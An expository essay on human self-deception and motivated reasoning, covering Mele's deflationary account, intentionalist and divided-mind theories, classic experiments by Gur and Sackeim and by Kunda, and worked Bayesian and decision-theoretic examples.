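# Self-deception and motivated reasoning: how they work, what they cost, and why they are hard to notice in oneself

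## Self-deception, motivated reasoning and the two puzzles they raise

Self-deception is acquiring or keeping a false belief against one's evidence because of a desire, a fear or some other motive. Philosophers have long argued about whether it is possible. Psychologists and economists mostly assume it happens and study how it works and what harm it does.

In a standard example from *Real Self-Deception* (Mele, 1998), Don has just had an article rejected by a journal and hopes that the journal made a mistake. He reads the referees' comments, decides that the referees misunderstood a crucial but complex point, and concludes that their objections do not justify the rejection. A few weeks later, he rereads the article and the comments more impartially, and it is clear to him that the referees were right.

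Don read the comments and had a reason for what he concluded, since referees do sometimes misunderstand. But his hope affected how much weight he gave to what he read. This is motivated reasoning: reasoning in which a goal other than accuracy affects which evidence a person seeks, how they weigh it, or when they stop searching. In *The case for motivated reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, which lead people to use the methods they consider most appropriate, from directional goals, which lead them to use the methods most likely to yield the conclusion they want. She also argued that directional goals have limited power, because people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a seemingly reasonable justification for it. Don could use "the referees misunderstood me" as such a justification, but probably not "the letter is a forgery".

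Motivated reasoning is a process that can result in self-deception, but it can also result in a true belief. If the referees really had misread the article, Don would have reasoned just as badly and been right. Mele would not call him deceived in that belief, because a person can only be deceived in believing something false. The motive also does not have to be a wish that the belief be true. A jealous husband may come to believe on scant evidence that his faithful wife is having an affair, though he wants it to be false. Philosophers call this "twisted" self-deception.

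### Error, wishful thinking, wilful ignorance and lying

If Don had been tired and skipped a line of the referees' report, he might have formed the same false belief by mistake. He would presumably change his mind once someone pointed out the line, because his belief wouldn't depend on hope.

Wishful thinking is harder to separate from self-deception. Before the letter came, Don may have felt sure of acceptance only because he wanted it, but he had little evidence against it then. Mele suggests that the difference may be the strength of the contrary evidence, and Van Leeuwen's *Self-Deception* (2013) draws the line in much the same place. This makes the boundary a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), philosophers who think that self-deceivers intend to deceive themselves draw a sharper boundary, because they hold that wishful thinking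 lacks this intention.

If Don instead suspects bad news and leaves the letter unopened, he is wilfully ignorant. In *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception*, Lynch describes the wilfully ignorant person as someone who has a warranted suspicion of some truth and could check it with reasonable effort, but deliberately does not. Lynch's example is Burke, whose symptoms could come from a harmless condition or from a mostly fatal and incurable one, and who avoids the doctor because he would rather not know. Burke is aware that he does not know, whereas Don, once he has explained the comments away, thinks he does. Lynch was arguing against the common practice of treating wilful ignorance as a kind of self-deception. Usage still varies, and Van Leeuwen allows the wilfully ignorant person a comforting belief as long as the evidence against it has not yet come in. Lynch's version is cleaner because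 it leaves the person with a suspicion and no settled belief either way.

A liar has an accurate belief and asserts something else. Van Leeuwen imagines Jeff, a candidate for office who attacks his opponent's policies as damaging to public schools when they are likely to help. Jeff may know the attack is false and make it anyway, or he may have wanted something to attack his opponent for and come to believe it. The audience could hear the same speech in both cases.

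### How far Don's belief departs from his evidence

To say how wrong Don went, one needs a notion of belief that comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability: in the example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses, someone who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. How far a piece of evidence should move a credence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its denial. (A horse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning has a 7/12 chance.) In this form Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, comes down to one multiplication, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out:

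odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 is equally probable either way, and leaves the odds where they were.

Let the claim be that Don's article has a serious flaw, so the journal was right to reject it. Suppose that before the letter Don is 70% confident that the article is sound, which puts his odds on a flaw at 3 to 7. Real authors are about this optimistic. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, how likely each paper was to be accepted. The median answer was 70%, although they had read in the question that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. That year it accepted 25.8%. Among papers given more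 than a 35% chance, those with higher predictions were not accepted more often. These results don't prove self-deception, since authors see their own work close up and may just misjudge the competition.

The bare fact of rejection should move Don less than one might expect. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at the same conference in which a random 10% of submissions went to two independent committees, without the committees being told. They disagreed about 23% of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews went out. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, and when one rejected a paper, the other did too 85.1% of the time. If the other committee's verdict stands in for the paper's merit, a rejection is 85.1/50.6, or about 1.7, times as probable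 for a weak paper as for a good one. The true ratio is probably higher, because the stand-in is itself noisy, though a journal may judge more or less consistently than a conference. With a ratio of 1.7, Don's odds on a flaw go from 3:7 to 5.1:7, a credence of about 0.42, so he may still reasonably think that the article is more likely sound than not.

Now suppose that objections as specific and well-founded as the referees' are eight times as probable if the article has a serious flaw as if it does not. (The eight is invented, but any fairly large number would make the same point.) The odds become 40.8:7, so Don's evidence warrants a credence of about 0.85 that the article has a serious flaw. But Don has decided that the referees misunderstood him, and objections based on a misunderstanding are just as likely for a sound article. He therefore in effect gives the comments a ratio of 1 and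 stays at 0.42. Mele suggests that readers who prefer degrees of belief should take "believes" to mean a credence above 0.5. By that standard Don believes, at 0.58, that the referees were wrong, while his evidence supports only 0.15, and the difference comes entirely from the ratio he gave the comments.

The same survey may include real cases like Don's, but its results don't establish that. After authors had read their initial reviews, Rastogi and colleagues asked whether their view of their own paper's contribution had changed. At least 30% of respondents said it had improved, both for papers the conference later accepted and for those it rejected. Some of these authors may have learned something true about their work, since reviews contain praise as well as criticism. The survey also received only about 12% of the possible responses.

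### What it does to his choices

A wrong credence matters in practice because people base their choices on it. The usual measure of a choice is expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the probability that the act leads to it. Utility means how much the person prefers an outcome to the alternatives.

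Suppose Don can either send the article unchanged to another journal or spend a month revising it first. Sending it unchanged is worth 10 to him if the article is sound and 0 if it is flawed, while revising it is worth 5 either way. Sending it unchanged has an expected utility of 5.8 given his own credence, so he sends it. But its expected utility is only about 1.5 given the credence his evidence warrants, so he should have revised it.

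Self-deception involves, or at least risks, two failures. The epistemic failure is that Don's credence departs from his evidence. The decision-theoretic failure is that the action he chooses on that credence serves his own goals less well than another he could have taken. Van Leeuwen gives everyday examples of the second failure. A parent self-deceptively believes that a son is good at maths, and so does not get him the tutor he needs. A businesswoman takes out a loan for a failing firm because she has persuaded herself that profits will come soon.

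The epistemic failure can occur without the decision-theoretic one. If hope had lowered Don's credence in a flaw only from 0.85 to 0.6, sending the article unchanged would have seemed worth 4 to him. He would still have revised it, so the bias would not have made that choice worse.

### The static puzzle and the dynamic puzzle

Don's case raises paradoxes only when we take the word "deception" seriously and ask who deceived whom. Mele sets out two arguments, each of which appears to show that nobody can deceive themselves.

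The static puzzle concerns the self-deceiver's state of mind:

1. To deceive someone into believing a claim, the deceiver must know, or at least truly believe, that the claim is false, and must cause the other person to believe it.
2. In self-deception the deceiver and the deceived are the same person.
3. So the self-deceiver believes the claim and also believes its denial.
4. Nobody can believe a claim and its denial at the same time.
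5. So nobody can deceive themselves.

The dynamic puzzle concerns the process:

1. Deceiving is something a person does intentionally.
2. Whatever a person does intentionally, they do knowingly.
3. So a self-deceiver knows that they are trying to make themselves believe something false.
4. A plan to deceive does not work on someone who knows the plan.
5. So nobody can deceive themselves.

Neither argument is conclusive, even on its own terms. In the static puzzle, the premises about deceiving show only that the self-deceiver starts with the true belief and ends with the false one, not that they hold both at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-deception also points out that a person can believe a claim and believe its denial without believing their conjunction, though holding both beliefs in full awareness seems impossible.

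Putting the static puzzle in terms of credence weakens it further. Credences above 0.5 in both a claim and its denial would add up to more than 1, which violates the laws of probability. But those laws describe how credences ought to fit together, and people can violate them. Bayesian epistemologists imagine an agent with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial, who would pay $75 and $30 for two bets, exactly one of which will pay $100, and so lose $5 for certain. Such a person is irrational, but not obviously impossible. Someone can also appear to have a divided belief without violating the laws of probability. Don believes, with a credence of 0.58, that the referees were wrong, but keeps a substantial suspicion, at 0.42, that they were right.

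Mele's counterexample to the dynamic puzzle is Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was particularly brilliant in class, knowing this is false and counting on forgetting that he made it up. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. Ike has deceived himself on purpose, so the puzzle's conclusion that this is impossible is false as stated. But the trick works only because he has forgotten the plan by then, and Mele grants that the case is remote from anything people ordinarily call self-deception.

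Both puzzles start from the stereotypical case of one person deceiving another, in which the deceiver knows the truth and misleads deliberately, and then apply that description to a single person. Mele replies that not all deceiving fits the description. He once told his son that some keys were on his desk, mistakenly thinking that they were. He deceived the boy in one dictionary sense, by causing him to believe something false, but he neither intended to mislead him nor disbelieved what he said. If self-deception requires only this weaker sense plus a motive, neither puzzle arises. Don need never have believed that the article deserved rejection, and he needs no plan to deceive himself.

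We can therefore find out whether ordinary self-deception has the structure of a con by looking at cases, but not by consulting a dictionary. Mele compares this question to the dispute over whether addiction is a disease. If the disease model explained addicts' behaviour badly, people would drop the model rather than conclude that there are no addicts.

The interpersonal model does explain why self-deception differs from an honest mistake and why people hold self-deceivers responsible for it. Anyone who rejects the model needs another explanation for both. A minority of philosophers have kept it and accepted that self-deception is impossible or incoherent. Others keep the intention to deceive but suppose that it is hidden because one part of the mind deceives another. Deflationary accounts, of which Mele's is the best known, hold that self-deception requires neither an intention to deceive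 nor a hidden true belief, and that desire directly biases how people handle evidence.

### Where the accounts part

Much of the disagreement is about whether the self-deceiver registers the truth at some level. Van Leeuwen's businesswoman avoids her accountant, which is hard to explain if she doesn't believe at any level that her firm is about to fail. Perhaps a suspicion is enough to make her avoid him, or perhaps she believes it unconsciously and merely avows the opposite.

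Psychologists have a different worry, about whether a motive is needed to explain the data at all. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the field, describes a problem of observational equivalence. People very often already believe what they want to be true, so a person who dismisses unwelcome evidence may be protecting a wish or may just be applying their prior beliefs. Don's arithmetic has the same problem, because an author who had sound, unmotivated grounds for thinking these referees careless would also have given their comments a ratio near 1.

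Another question is whether self-deception benefits people overall. By the numbers above, Don's self-deception loses him a month or a publication, but those numbers don't include the few weeks in which he felt better, or anything he might have gained by defending his article to colleagues with real conviction.

It is also unclear how far people can notice their own self-deception. The philosopher Richard Holton argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that self-deceivers must be mistaken about themselves as well as about the world. On his view, a woman who readily admits that she ignores certain facts because they would undermine a cherished belief is wilfully ignorant, not self-deceived. If Holton is right, failing to notice it is part of self-deception, and people who notice that they are deceiving themselves have already begun to stop.

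## The view that one part of the mind deceives another

Intentionalist philosophers think that self-deceivers in some sense mean to deceive themselves. They model self-deception on lying to another person, so they have to explain how Don could set out to believe that the referees were wrong and then be fooled by his own plan. Most do this by separating the deceiver from the victim, either in time or into different parts of the mind.

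They think the view is worth defending because an intention would explain why self-deception is selective. People often want something to be true without coming to believe it. Encyclopedia.com's entry on self-deception cites the philosopher William Talbott's example of a driver on a steep mountain road who hears frightening noises when pressing the brakes. The driver badly wants the brakes to be fine, but does not conclude that they are. If self-deception requires an intention, then perhaps Don formed one and the driver did not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that this still leaves unexplained why Don formed the intention and the driver didn't. Deflationists explain the contrast by how harmful each mistake would be.

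Intention would also explain why we blame self-deceivers. Van Fraassen (1985) writes that saying you deceived yourself implies you are to blame for how you reached a false opinion, and that in the clearest cases one could add, "You really knew all along". But blame may not require an intention to deceive. Gibson (2020), in *Self-deception as omission*, suggests that the comforting belief often arises from biased processes that nobody planned, and that the person then chooses not to investigate further because they would rather keep believing it. On that account, Don is to blame for leaving the comments in a drawer for weeks, whatever first made him misread them.

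Intentionalists also rely on intention to distinguish self-deception sharply from wishful thinking, so it matters exactly what the person intends. Perring (1997), in *Direct, fully intentional self-deception is also real*, describes people who deliberately ignore the evidence for an upsetting conclusion, knowing that they are putting their peace of mind before the truth. Mele replies that a person can intentionally ignore evidence without intending to deceive themselves. Likewise, Bob can intentionally punch Al in the arm and rupture some capillaries without intending to rupture them.

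### Separation in time

Suppose an official has done something illegal. She destroys the records and writes false diary entries and emails, knowing that she will probably forget having done so. When investigators question her a year later, she has forgotten. She reads her diary and sincerely believes she was not involved.

The official, like Ike the prankster, escapes both puzzles by forgetting. Roy Sorensen, who defends this approach, describes self-deception as an event scattered over time and thinks the paradox comes from mistaking part of the event for the whole. José Luis Bermúdez adds that the plan need not be forgotten all at once. According to Baghramian and Nicholson's *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, he grants that people know what they are doing when they carry out a simple intention, such as knocking on a door, but argues that they can lose track of a long-range intention while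 still acting on it.

Some people could even remember their plan to deceive themselves and still keep the belief it produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an atheist who sets out to acquire a belief in God because it seems the best bet. Once he believes, he may recall how he started and thank God for leading him to the truth by such poor means. His intention only starts the process, which then continues through what Mark Johnston calls "autonomous means", such as fading memory and the tendency to believe what one practises.

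Few ordinary cases look like this. Don explains the comments away while he is reading them, so he has no time to forget anything. Baghramian and Nicholson also object that spreading self-deception over time removes the conflict that made it puzzling, because the official feels no tension between what she believes and what she knows. One could also argue that, although she wrote the entries dishonestly, she isn't reasoning badly when she believes them a year later, because her belief fits the evidence she has. An honest investigator who trusted the same diary would conclude the same thing.

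### Separation within the mind

Donald Davidson wanted to explain how someone could hold both beliefs at once. Applied to Don, his account has three steps. First, Don believes, because of the comments, that the referees are probably right. Second, that thought motivates him to try to believe the opposite, even if he does so only by turning his attention elsewhere. Third, the unwelcome belief remains alongside the welcome one, because it keeps motivating him to maintain the welcome one.

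For this to work, Don must never put the two beliefs together, so Davidson supposes a boundary between them. The boundary also keeps Don from applying a principle he accepts, that people should give most credence to whatever their total evidence best supports. It doesn't divide him into several agents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* quotes Davidson, who describes the self-deceiver's mind only as "not wholly integrated" and denies that it contains "autonomous territories".

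David Pears went further and thought that a subsystem forms around the wish for the irrational belief and becomes a separate centre of agency. The subsystem wants the rest of the person to hold the belief, and knows that this won't happen if the person considers the thought "I have no good reason to believe this", so it blocks that thought. *Self-Deception and Confabulation* applies this to a doctor who irrationally believes that he does not have cancer. The doctor also has a cautionary belief that he is being irrational, but the subsystem contains it and keeps it from countering the irrational belief. Amélie Rorty divided the self even more, into relatively autonomous parts with their own beliefs, desires and intentions.

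With agents like these, both puzzles disappear, because one agent knows the truth and the plan and the other knows neither. But if one agent is deceiving another, it is no longer obvious that anybody is deceiving themselves. Johnston also asked why the deceiving subsystem should be interested in the deception, since the comfort goes to the part that believes the falsehood, while the subsystem still knows the bad news and has to do the deceiving.

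Another objection, raised by the philosopher Sissela Bok, is that the subagents might themselves have to be split into smaller selves that deceive one another, and so on without end. This regress is not inevitable, because one part could deceive another just as one person deceives another, without the deceived part being divided itself. But anyone who describes subagents as enough like people to want things and make plans has to explain why those subagents couldn't deceive themselves too.

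Davidson's account avoids these objections because it has no subagents, but his boundary is hard to explain for another reason. Don's unwelcome belief has to be cut off from his reasoning and still control what he does with the evidence. Baghramian and Nicholson raise this problem for a similar proposal by Brian McLaughlin, in which the true belief is inaccessible but helps maintain the false one. They ask what would keep such a barrier in place, and how inaccessible a belief can be if it still affects how a person judges the evidence.

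Talbott treats self-deception as intentional without dividing the mind. In a commentary on Mele's article, he argues that people can do things intentionally without knowing that they are doing them, which denies the second premise of the dynamic puzzle. On his account, self-deceivers intend only to bias their thinking towards a claim. They have reason to do so if they would rather believe the claim whether or not it is true. Given those preferences and some assumptions that Talbott regards as usually uncontroversial, biasing their thinking has a higher expected utility than not biasing it.

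Talbott's condition is fairly demanding. On the numbers used earlier, if the article is flawed, Don gets 0 by believing in it and sending it off, and 5 by accepting the flaw and revising. So he meets the condition only if the comfort of believing is worth more than 5 to him. The driver on the mountain road does not meet it, since no amount of comfort is worth a crash. Talbott can therefore explain why Don forms the intention and the driver doesn't. But the explanation comes from what each stands to gain and lose, and it isn't clear what the unconscious intention adds to it. Some psychologists have reported that people can pursue goals flexibly without being conscious of them, which would make such intentions less strange, though both the research and its application to self-deception are controversial.

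### The voice-recognition experiments

The psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim tried to show experimentally that people can hold two contradictory beliefs at once. Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception: A concept in search of a phenomenon*, gave four conditions as necessary and sufficient for self-deception:

1. The person holds two contradictory beliefs.
2. The person holds them at the same time.
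3. The person is not aware of holding one of them.
4. The person has a motive for not being aware of it.

In their first experiment, Gur and Sackeim played recorded voices to 60 undergraduates, who said whether each voice was their own. They also measured the students' bodily reactions, including the skin's electrical response, which tends to change when people hear themselves. Some students said their own voice was somebody else's, yet showed the bodily response that goes with recognising it. Gur and Sackeim took the spoken answer as evidence of one belief and the bodily response as evidence of the opposite belief. Further measures indicated that the students did not know they had made mistakes.

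In the second experiment, another 60 students first experienced either success or failure. Those who had failed misidentified their own voices more often, and those who had succeeded misidentified other people's voices more often. Gur and Sackeim had predicted this on the theory that people avoid confronting themselves when they feel bad about themselves.

Mele doubts that the bodily response shows a belief. The body may react to one's own voice at a lower threshold than the mind needs to form any belief, even an unconscious one, about whose voice it is. The psychologists Douglas and Gibbins obtained similar results with the voices of acquaintances, so perhaps the body registered only that the voice was familiar, which does not contradict "that isn't me". After Sackeim and Gur accused them of a logical error, Gibbins and Douglas maintained in *Voice recognition and self-deception* (1985)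 that the data could be explained without self-deception.

Sackeim and Gur later complained, in a commentary on Mele's article, that he seemed to accept only what people say as evidence of what they believe, which would mean that no experiment could reveal a belief someone is unaware of. They pointed out that lie detection relies on bodily responses too. Mele answered that actions and physiological tests can be evidence of belief, and that he objected only to their tests and what they inferred from them. His objection seems right, because the effect of success and failure is decent evidence that motives influenced the students' answers, but that could happen whether or not the students held a second belief they were unaware of. Quattrone and Tversky's cold-water experiment, which they interpreted using the same four conditions, is open to a similar objection.

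Neil Levy has proposed anosognosia as an example. Patients with anosognosia apparently believe that nothing is wrong with them but behave in ways that suggest some awareness of their condition. According to *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?*, Levy thinks these patients really do hold contradictory beliefs and so answer Mele's challenge to produce such a case. But Mele is reluctant to count a delusion as self-deception if a cognitive deficit causes it, and here too someone has to show that the signs of awareness amount to a belief.

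### Ellen's grades

The more usual argument for a hidden true belief starts from everyday behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ellen, who says that she is doing well in her biology class. She never looks at her test results, and says she doesn't need to. When her teacher tries to talk to her after class, she rushes off, and she ignores an email from him with the subject line "your class performance". She dreads reading it. If she believed that she was doing well, the argument goes, she would have nothing to dread, so at some level she must know that she isn't.

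Mele replies that a suspicion would be enough. If Ellen is 70% confident that she is doing well, she believes it by his standard, but a 30% chance of failing is enough to make an email from the teacher unwelcome.

Lynch (2012), in *On the "Tension" Inherent in Self-Deception*, develops this reply, arguing that self-deceivers rarely convince themselves completely. He cites an experiment by Kunda in which people with a personal reason to reject a health warning rated how convincing it was at about 3 on a six-point scale, on average, compared with about 3.5 for everyone else. The doubt that self-deceivers retain bothers them because they have a stake in the answer. It also makes their mixed behaviour sensible, as when a patient who is unsure whether he will recover both draws up a will and books a summer holiday.

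Lynch grants that suspicion does not fit every case. Tamar Gendler imagines a man who rejects a diagnosis of terminal illness and explains the evidence away. He is then offered a drug that would cure the illness but harm anyone without it, and he takes it. Lynch agrees with Gendler that the man really believed he was ill. Denying the diagnosis in conversation carried no risk, whereas refusing the drug could have been fatal, so taking it is better evidence of his belief than his denials are. Lynch classes such behaviour as escapism, in which a person avoids thinking about a truth they know, and not as self-deception.

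But how much the man's choice shows about his beliefs depends on the stakes. Suppose the drug would do him 100 units of good if he is ill and 10 units of harm if he is well. He should then take it whenever he thinks the probability that he is ill is above 1/11, or about 0.09, so he could sensibly take it while 90% confident that he is well. His choice would show that he believes he is ill only if the drug would harm a healthy person at least as much as it would help a sick one. The same applies to Eric Funkhouser's example of Nicole, who insists that her husband is faithful but avoids the places where she might find him with another woman. Going elsewhere is very little trouble for her, so a slight suspicion would explain why she does it.

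A better test would be to offer Ellen an even-money bet on her grade, privately and for enough money to matter. She should bet that she is failing if she believes it, and that she is passing if she only suspects that she is failing.

### Replacing one of the beliefs

Suppose Ellen bets against herself while saying, apparently sincerely, that she is doing well. Several philosophers would conclude that she believes only the unwelcome truth, and that her seemingly comforting belief is really some other mental state.

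Robert Audi thinks the comforting claim in self-deception is a sincere avowal. If Ellen is deceiving herself about how well she is doing, for example, she is disposed to tell herself and others that she is doing well, but unconsciously believes that she is not. The evidence would favour Audi's view if she made this claim but almost never acted as if it were true.

Gendler thinks Ellen is pretending, by imagining a world where she is doing well. The pretence can feel as vivid as a belief and can guide what she does, but she doesn't check it against the evidence. If this is right, we would expect her to act the part even when she is alone, perhaps by choosing next year's advanced biology courses, and to stop as soon as doing so began to harm her.

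According to Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández, Ellen is wrong about what she believes. She thinks she believes she is doing well, but she doesn't believe it. One could test this by asking her beforehand how she would bet. If they are right, she should sincerely predict that she would bet on herself, and then be surprised to find that she won't.

Baghramian and Nicholson credit Van Leeuwen with an objection to all such substitutes for belief. Beliefs cause people to act, and self-deceivers often do act on the comforting claim. The businesswoman in his example took out a loan against the profits she expected. Her borrowing is hard to explain if she merely avowed that profits were coming, and a substitute that could make her borrow is hard to distinguish from a belief. Mele and Lynch also ask in what sense someone who doesn't believe the falsehood has been deceived. Funkhouser and Fernández have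 the best answer, since Ellen, in their example, does have a false belief, though it is about herself and not about biology.

Chan and Rowbottom (2019), in *Self-deception and shifting degrees of belief*, still explain self-deception in terms of belief, but argue that a self-deceiver's degrees of belief may be highly unstable. In their example, a husband is confident that his spouse is faithful, but his confidence plummets when he meets evidence to the contrary. His despair reminds him how much he wants her to be faithful, which draws his attention to signs of her love, until he is again more confident than his evidence warrants. His degree of belief is never 0 or 1, and he need not be confident at the same time that she is faithful and that she is unfaithful, so the static puzzle does not arise.

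To tell this apart from a steady suspicion, one would have to measure Ellen's confidence repeatedly, for instance by asking her before the teacher's email arrives, just afterwards and again that evening what odds she would bet at. If her confidence fell after the email but recovered by evening, when she had learned nothing new about her grades, that would be evidence against a steady suspicion. The fall alone would prove little, because an email with that subject line is a good reason to be less confident.

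## The view that desire biases the handling of evidence

If Ellen has no hidden true belief and no plan to deceive herself, deflationists have to explain how wanting something to be true can change her interpretation of the evidence. Mele thinks psychologists have already found most of the explanation. People make certain mistakes about evidence even when they don't care what the answer is, and a desire can trigger the same mistakes.

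### Four routes from a wish to a belief

Don's treatment of the referees' comments is an example of what Mele calls negative misinterpretation, because Don would easily have seen how strong the comments were if not for his hope.

In positive misinterpretation, a person takes evidence against a belief as support for it. Sid is very fond of Roz, who refuses to go out with him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend. He decides that she is testing his love by playing hard to get, and counts her refusal as evidence that she loves him.

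Selective attention affects which evidence a person thinks about. For example, Beth is a twelve-year-old whose father has recently died. She likes looking at photographs of him playing with her, and it hurts her to look at those of him with her brothers, so she spends her time on the first kind. She comes to believe that she was his favourite, although the family albums show that he much preferred her brothers' company.

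The fourth route is selective evidence-gathering. *When Are We Self-Deceived?* (Mele, 2012) gives the example of Betty, who works on a political campaign. She has heard rumours that her candidate is sexist and hopes they are false. She searches his voting record for signs that he is not sexist, and asks people in her own campaign office what he is like. She finds some fairly obscure evidence in his favour and misses weightier evidence against him that was easier to find.

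These routes correspond to different mistakes in the arithmetic of updating. Don changes a likelihood ratio of 8 to 1. Sid turns a ratio that counts against his hope into one that counts for it. Beth leaves some of her evidence out of the multiplication, and Betty never collects some of hers. So Betty may correctly weigh everything she has read, and her only mistake may be not allowing for where she looked.

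A person can also protect an initially reasonable belief in several ways at once. Sam has had good evidence for years that his wife, Sally, would never have an affair. Then she starts coming home late, and a friend tells him that she has been out at a theatre and a bar with a Mr Jones. Sam reasons that she would hide an affair, so the public outings show that she isn't having one. He also asks her for an explanation, and she helps him explain the evidence away.

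Mele's explanation of how desires bias the handling of evidence starts from biases that need no motive. Vivid information affects people's beliefs more than dull information does, although critics have questioned the studies behind this claim. People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They may think that far more English words start with "r" than have "r" as their third letter, because words that start with "r" are easier to think of. And people who are testing a hypothesis tend to look for evidence that confirms it, even if they hold it only tentatively. A desire can affect which hypothesis they test. Don's hope leads him to ask whether the referees misunderstood him, and he then looks for signs that they did. If he had asked whether they were right, the same bias would have led him to look for signs that they were.

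None of this requires an intention to deceive oneself. Beth chooses to look at the happy photographs because they comfort her, and the false belief is a side effect.

### Mele's conditions

Mele proposes four conditions that are together enough for someone to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats evidence that is relevant, or at least seems relevant, in a motivationally biased way.
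3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a non-deviant way.
4. The evidence the person has at the time supports the belief's denial more strongly than the belief.

The third condition excludes cases in which bias leads to a false belief only by accident. In a commentary on Mele's article, Audi imagines wanting to believe that a plane crashed because of a mechanical failure. He seeks out people he expects to agree, but one of them thinks it was a bomb and convinces him. If the cause was mechanical, his biased search has led him to a false belief that his total evidence counts against, yet he hardly seems self-deceived. Mele replies that the search caused the belief by an abnormal route. That seems right, but Mele has not said exactly what makes a route normal, and he calls specifying it a difficult technical task.

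Mele does not think the fourth condition is necessary. He would call Betty self-deceived even if she had searched so selectively that the evidence she ended up with favoured her candidate.

In 2012 Mele accepted two further conditions:

5. The person consciously believes at the time that there is a significant chance that the belief is false.
6. The belief is a product of reflective, critical reasoning, and the person is wrong to regard that reasoning as properly directed.

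The fifth condition is for philosophers who think that self-deception requires some tension or doubt, though it may not satisfy all of them. Porcher, in *Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception*, argues that self-deceivers' behaviour is too conflicted for us to credit them with a single false belief. The sixth comes from an objection by Dion Scott-Kakures about self-knowledge. He describes a hungry cat that hears a noise, mistakes it for the sound of food being shaken into her bowl, and runs to the kitchen. If cats have beliefs, hunger has given this one a false belief, but few people would say that she has deceived herself. Scott-Kakures thinks this is because she has not reasoned reflectively about the noise, and so can't be mistaken about what is guiding her reasoning. Human self-deceivers think that they are following the evidence when a desire is directing their inquiry. Holton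 similarly claims that self-deceivers must be wrong about themselves.

Adding these conditions did not make Mele's view harder to defend, because a longer list of jointly sufficient conditions makes a weaker claim. On the earlier numbers, Don meets all six. He gives a credence of 0.42 to the referees being right, and he would say that he had judged their comments on their merits. Mele would still call someone like Don self-deceived if that person had no doubts at all, but philosophers who consider tension essential disagree.

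### The caffeine experiments

Mele's examples show how a desire could bias belief, but they are invented. For evidence that it happens, he relies heavily on Kunda's work. According to her 1990 theory, people who want to reach a particular conclusion search their memories in a biased way and construct beliefs that justify it. Their desire can also affect which hypotheses they consider, which rules of inference they use and how good they think the evidence is. Since they still need a justification that seems reasonable to them, we should expect them to shift their beliefs towards what they want without ignoring the evidence altogether.

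In an experiment Kunda published in 1987, 75 female and 86 male undergraduates read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. It said that caffeine raised the concentration of a substance called cAMP in the breast and so caused fibrocystic disease, which in its advanced stages was associated with breast cancer. The students then rated on a six-point scale how convinced they were of these connections. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who consumed little. The men, whom the article did not threaten, served as a control group. They were considerably more convinced than the women who consumed a lot, and male heavy consumers were, if anything, slightly more convinced than male light consumers.

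Kunda also ran a version in which the reported hazards were relatively modest, and in it the women who consumed a lot of caffeine were no less convinced than those who consumed little.

A woman who has drunk coffee for years without trouble has some evidence that it is safe for her, so she might doubt the article without any motive. But she would have had the same evidence when the article described only modest hazards, and the difference disappeared in that version. The men's results also suggest that heavy consumers are not just generally more sceptical of bad news about caffeine. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the threat itself made a difference, though women who knew their own habits may also have found the more alarming claim less plausible.

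Kunda's results don't show how the threatened women came to doubt the article. They may have read it more critically or avoided the worrying parts. Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, describes a replication by Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken that tested both explanations. They compared women who drank no coffee with women who drank two to seven cups a day. The article they used contained four research reports, three that supported a link between caffeine and the disease and one that did not. Liberman and Chaiken had planted methodological flaws in each report.

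A memory test showed that the coffee drinkers had not avoided the threatening reports. But when asked for strengths and weaknesses, they listed significantly more weaknesses in the reports that supported the link, and fewer in the one that did not, than the women who drank no coffee. Those women found about as many weaknesses in each kind of report. So the coffee drinkers seem to have handled the evidence as Don did. Other people handle it as Betty did. When the psychologist Dieter Frey led some people to believe that they had done badly on an intelligence test, they preferred to read articles critical of such tests.

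### What each mistake would cost

Mele also draws on a theory of everyday hypothesis testing developed by the psychologists James Friedrich, Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman. In their view, people test hypotheses mainly to avoid harmful mistakes, and only secondarily to find the truth. People demand more evidence for a claim if wrongly believing it would be harmful, and less if wrongly rejecting it would be.

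Decision theory gives this idea an exact form. Suppose that wrongly accepting a claim costs A, wrongly rejecting it costs B, and being right costs nothing. Someone with a credence of c in the claim faces an expected cost of (1 − c) × A if they accept it and c × B if they reject it. Accepting is cheaper when

c > A / (A + B)

A chocolate lover who gets mild headaches might wonder whether chocolate is the cause. She would like to accept the claim that it isn't. If she wrongly accepts this, she will keep having mild headaches, a loss of 1. If she wrongly rejects it, she will give up chocolate for nothing, a loss of 4. Her threshold is therefore 1/5, so she should accept the claim and keep eating chocolate if her credence in it is above 0.2. Her friend has severe migraines and doesn't much like chocolate, so the friend's losses are reversed and her threshold is 4/5. If each has a credence of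 0.3 that chocolate is harmless, the chocolate lover should keep eating it and the friend should stop.

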